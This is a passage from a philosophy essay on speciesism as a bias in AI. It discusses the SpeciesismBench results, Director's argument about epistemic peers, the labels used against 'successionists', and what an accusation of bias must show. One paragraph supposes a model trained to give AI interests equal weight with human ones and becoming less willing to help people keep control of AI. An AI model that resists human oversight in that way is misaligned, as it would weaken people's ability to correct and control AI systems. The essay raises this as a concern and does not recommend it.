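Once people count a view as a bias, they can measure it and try to reduce it. In 2022, Thilo Hagendorff, Singer and two colleagues proposed that the field of AI fairness treat speciesism as one more bias to correct. They argued that researchers already trying to remove racism and sexism from AI systems had overlooked discrimination against animals, which image-recognition systems, language models and recommendation systems pick up from their training data.

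In 2025 Monika Jotautaitė, Caviola, Hagendorff and another colleague published SpeciesismBench, a benchmark of 1,003 test items for comparing how well language models recognise speciesist statements and whether they condemn them. The models usually recognised them but seldom condemned them. In other tests, the models were more likely than people to save one human rather than several animals. But they showed no preference for the human when the human and the animal had equal mental abilities, and they tended to save the animal when it had greater abilities.

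Whether these models are speciesist depends on what the word means. On the definition used here, saving one human before several animals isn't speciesist if the human has more to lose than all of them together. The models' answers look more like personism. A benchmark that marked them down for saving the human would penalise a moral theory that Singer's critics and some of his allies take seriously.

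Correcting a model is easy to defend when its answers deny that fish can feel pain, which is a doubtful factual claim, or when it helps to excuse cruelty to pigs but refuses to do so for dogs, which is inconsistent. But when a model's answer gives more weight to a human's pain than to a pig's equal pain, it takes one side in an argument that philosophers haven't settled. Nearly everyone agrees on the right answers about racism before testing starts, whereas the people who write the questions about speciesism choose the answers themselves, and users of the model may never learn that anyone chose them.

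The choice could matter more if someone applied the same scoring to machines. A developer might train a model to give a computer program's interests the same weight as a person's, on the grounds that anything else is speciesist. The leading companies say they want models to help people keep control of AI, but this model could be less willing to do so. Its opinion would also do little to settle the dispute between Page and Musk, since it would have learned that opinion from the scoring.

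### Can well-informed people be prejudiced?

Samuel Director thinks that, whether or not speciesism is true, critics should stop calling it a prejudice. In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, he says a belief is based on prejudice if its holder is irrational, ignores the evidence and has bad motives. He then considers "epistemic peers" on a question, people who reason about it equally well, know the arguments equally well and are equally sincere.

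Suppose Anna rejects speciesism and Sam accepts it. Both are experts on animal ethics, and each regards the other as a peer. Anna can think Sam is wrong, but she can't also call him prejudiced. That would imply he is irrational, careless and insincere, when she believes he reasons as well as she does, has read as much and is as honest. Director thinks real philosophers are in this position. He lists Williams, Diamond, T. M. Scanlon and Martha Nussbaum among those who accept speciesism or something that implies it. He answers the suggestion that they are only making excuses for how they already live by pointing out that Kagan agreed with Singer for almost forty years before changing his mind.

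Director doesn't want to excuse racists in the same way. He argues that nobody today can know the evidence, weigh it honestly and still be a racist, so an informed opponent doesn't have to accept any racist as a peer.

The best objection to Director's test is that it makes prejudice depend too much on how people reach a belief and too little on what they believe. Magaña imagines someone raised in a sealed community where family and teachers taught him racism. He may have reasoned sensibly from what he was told, but most of us would still call his racism a prejudice. Aristotle is a harder case for the test. He argued that some people are slaves by nature, and he knew that others thought slavery was contrary to nature. One of those critics might well have regarded Aristotle as a peer, or better. By Director's test, that critic couldn't have called Aristotle's defence of slavery a prejudice,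 although it is a very clear example of one.

Magaña himself doesn't put much weight on this objection, since critics can drop the word "prejudice" and call speciesism unjustified discrimination, which intelligent and honest people may practise. That seems right, so although Director's argument gives Anna a good reason to argue with Sam instead of insulting him, it doesn't support Sam's view.

The example of Aristotle also shows why the label can be useful. People rarely recognize their own prejudices. Thomas Taylor expected readers of his satire on Wollstonecraft to find it obvious that women shouldn't have equal rights, and many of them probably did. A person who finds it obvious that humans count for more has the same feeling, and can't tell from it alone whether she is right. Pigs can't challenge her, as Williams noted, so they depend on other people to ask whether her view is a prejudice.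 Comparing "because she's human" with "because he's white" is a quick way to ask this, and people who dislike the comparison should still be able to answer it.

But the fact that a conviction feels obvious isn't evidence that it's wrong either. It also seems obvious that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and nobody should give that up because earlier generations were sure of things that turned out to be false. Twentieth-century revolutionaries sometimes dismissed scruples about killing as bourgeois sentiment, and they were wrong to do so. The comparison with past prejudices gives someone a reason to re-examine her conviction, but what she should conclude depends on what she finds.

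### Traitors and sick freaks

Opponents of succession use labels in the same way. Truthdig puts Page in a "pro-extinctionist" group, which it describes as people who aren't bothered by the possibility of human extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about. Those attitudes are very different, and someone who asks why it would matter if machines became cleverer than us may not want anybody to die. We also know what Page said on the subject mostly from someone he had quarrelled with.

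Kulveit's readers discussed which slogans would work best against successionism. One suggested that replacing humanity with AI was "literally fascism" and would betray humanity. Another thought there might be a place in public debate for telling successionists to stop trying to murder our children and calling them "sick freaks", but admitted that this was hostile and not very satisfying intellectually. Others worried that such slogans would divide people further.

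Shiller wants people to choose to have fewer children. Talk of murder would be accurate if he proposed to build machines that will kill people, but he has ruled that out, so accusing him of it doesn't refute him. Like the argument against Musk, this one uses a word in two senses. "Successionist" first means anyone who would accept artificial minds in humanity's place, and then only those who would use force to put them there. Calling successionists traitors also assumes that they owe humanity their loyalty. Williams thought most of us feel such a loyalty, but Singer doesn't feel it, and being called a traitor gives him no reason to.

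Anger at successionists is more understandable than anger at people who prefer humanity, because a successionist with a large AI company could do a lot of harm, while a woman who wants her great-grandchildren to be human threatens nobody who exists. This danger is a good reason to watch what successionists do and to stop any who would use force, but it doesn't show where Shiller's argument goes wrong.

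### What a charge of bias has to show

To show that Musk was a speciesist, Page would have had to say whose interests Musk was discounting. He might have named conscious machines, but none were known to exist, and wanting humanity to survive doesn't commit anyone to mistreating such machines if they come to exist. If Musk merely wanted humanity to survive, "speciesist" was the wrong word, and to disagree with him Page would have needed an argument about what is worth preserving.

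Suppose Musk had gone further and said that a machine's pain would count for less than a human's equal pain. Page would then have needed to find out whether species was the reason. He could have asked whether Musk would still help the human first if the machine were certainly conscious, suffered exactly as much and had just as much to lose. If Musk said he wouldn't, his earlier answer came from a doubt about machine minds, and better evidence might change it. If he said he would, Page would have shown that Musk favours humans as such, but would still have had to explain why that is a mistake without relying on a principle Musk had already rejected. He might have pointed out that Musk wouldn't accept the same reasoning about skin colour, and asked what made species different. Musk might have had an answer, perhaps one like Williams's.

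Page could instead have tried to explain Musk's view by its causes, such as fear, vanity or a childhood spent reading science fiction. He would have had to show that these causes accounted for most of Musk's confidence, that they would have had the same effect if Musk had been wrong, and that Musk had no other good reason for his view. He would also have had to ask the same questions about his own belief that AI would bring utopia, which he held while running Google and trying to buy the AI company DeepMind.
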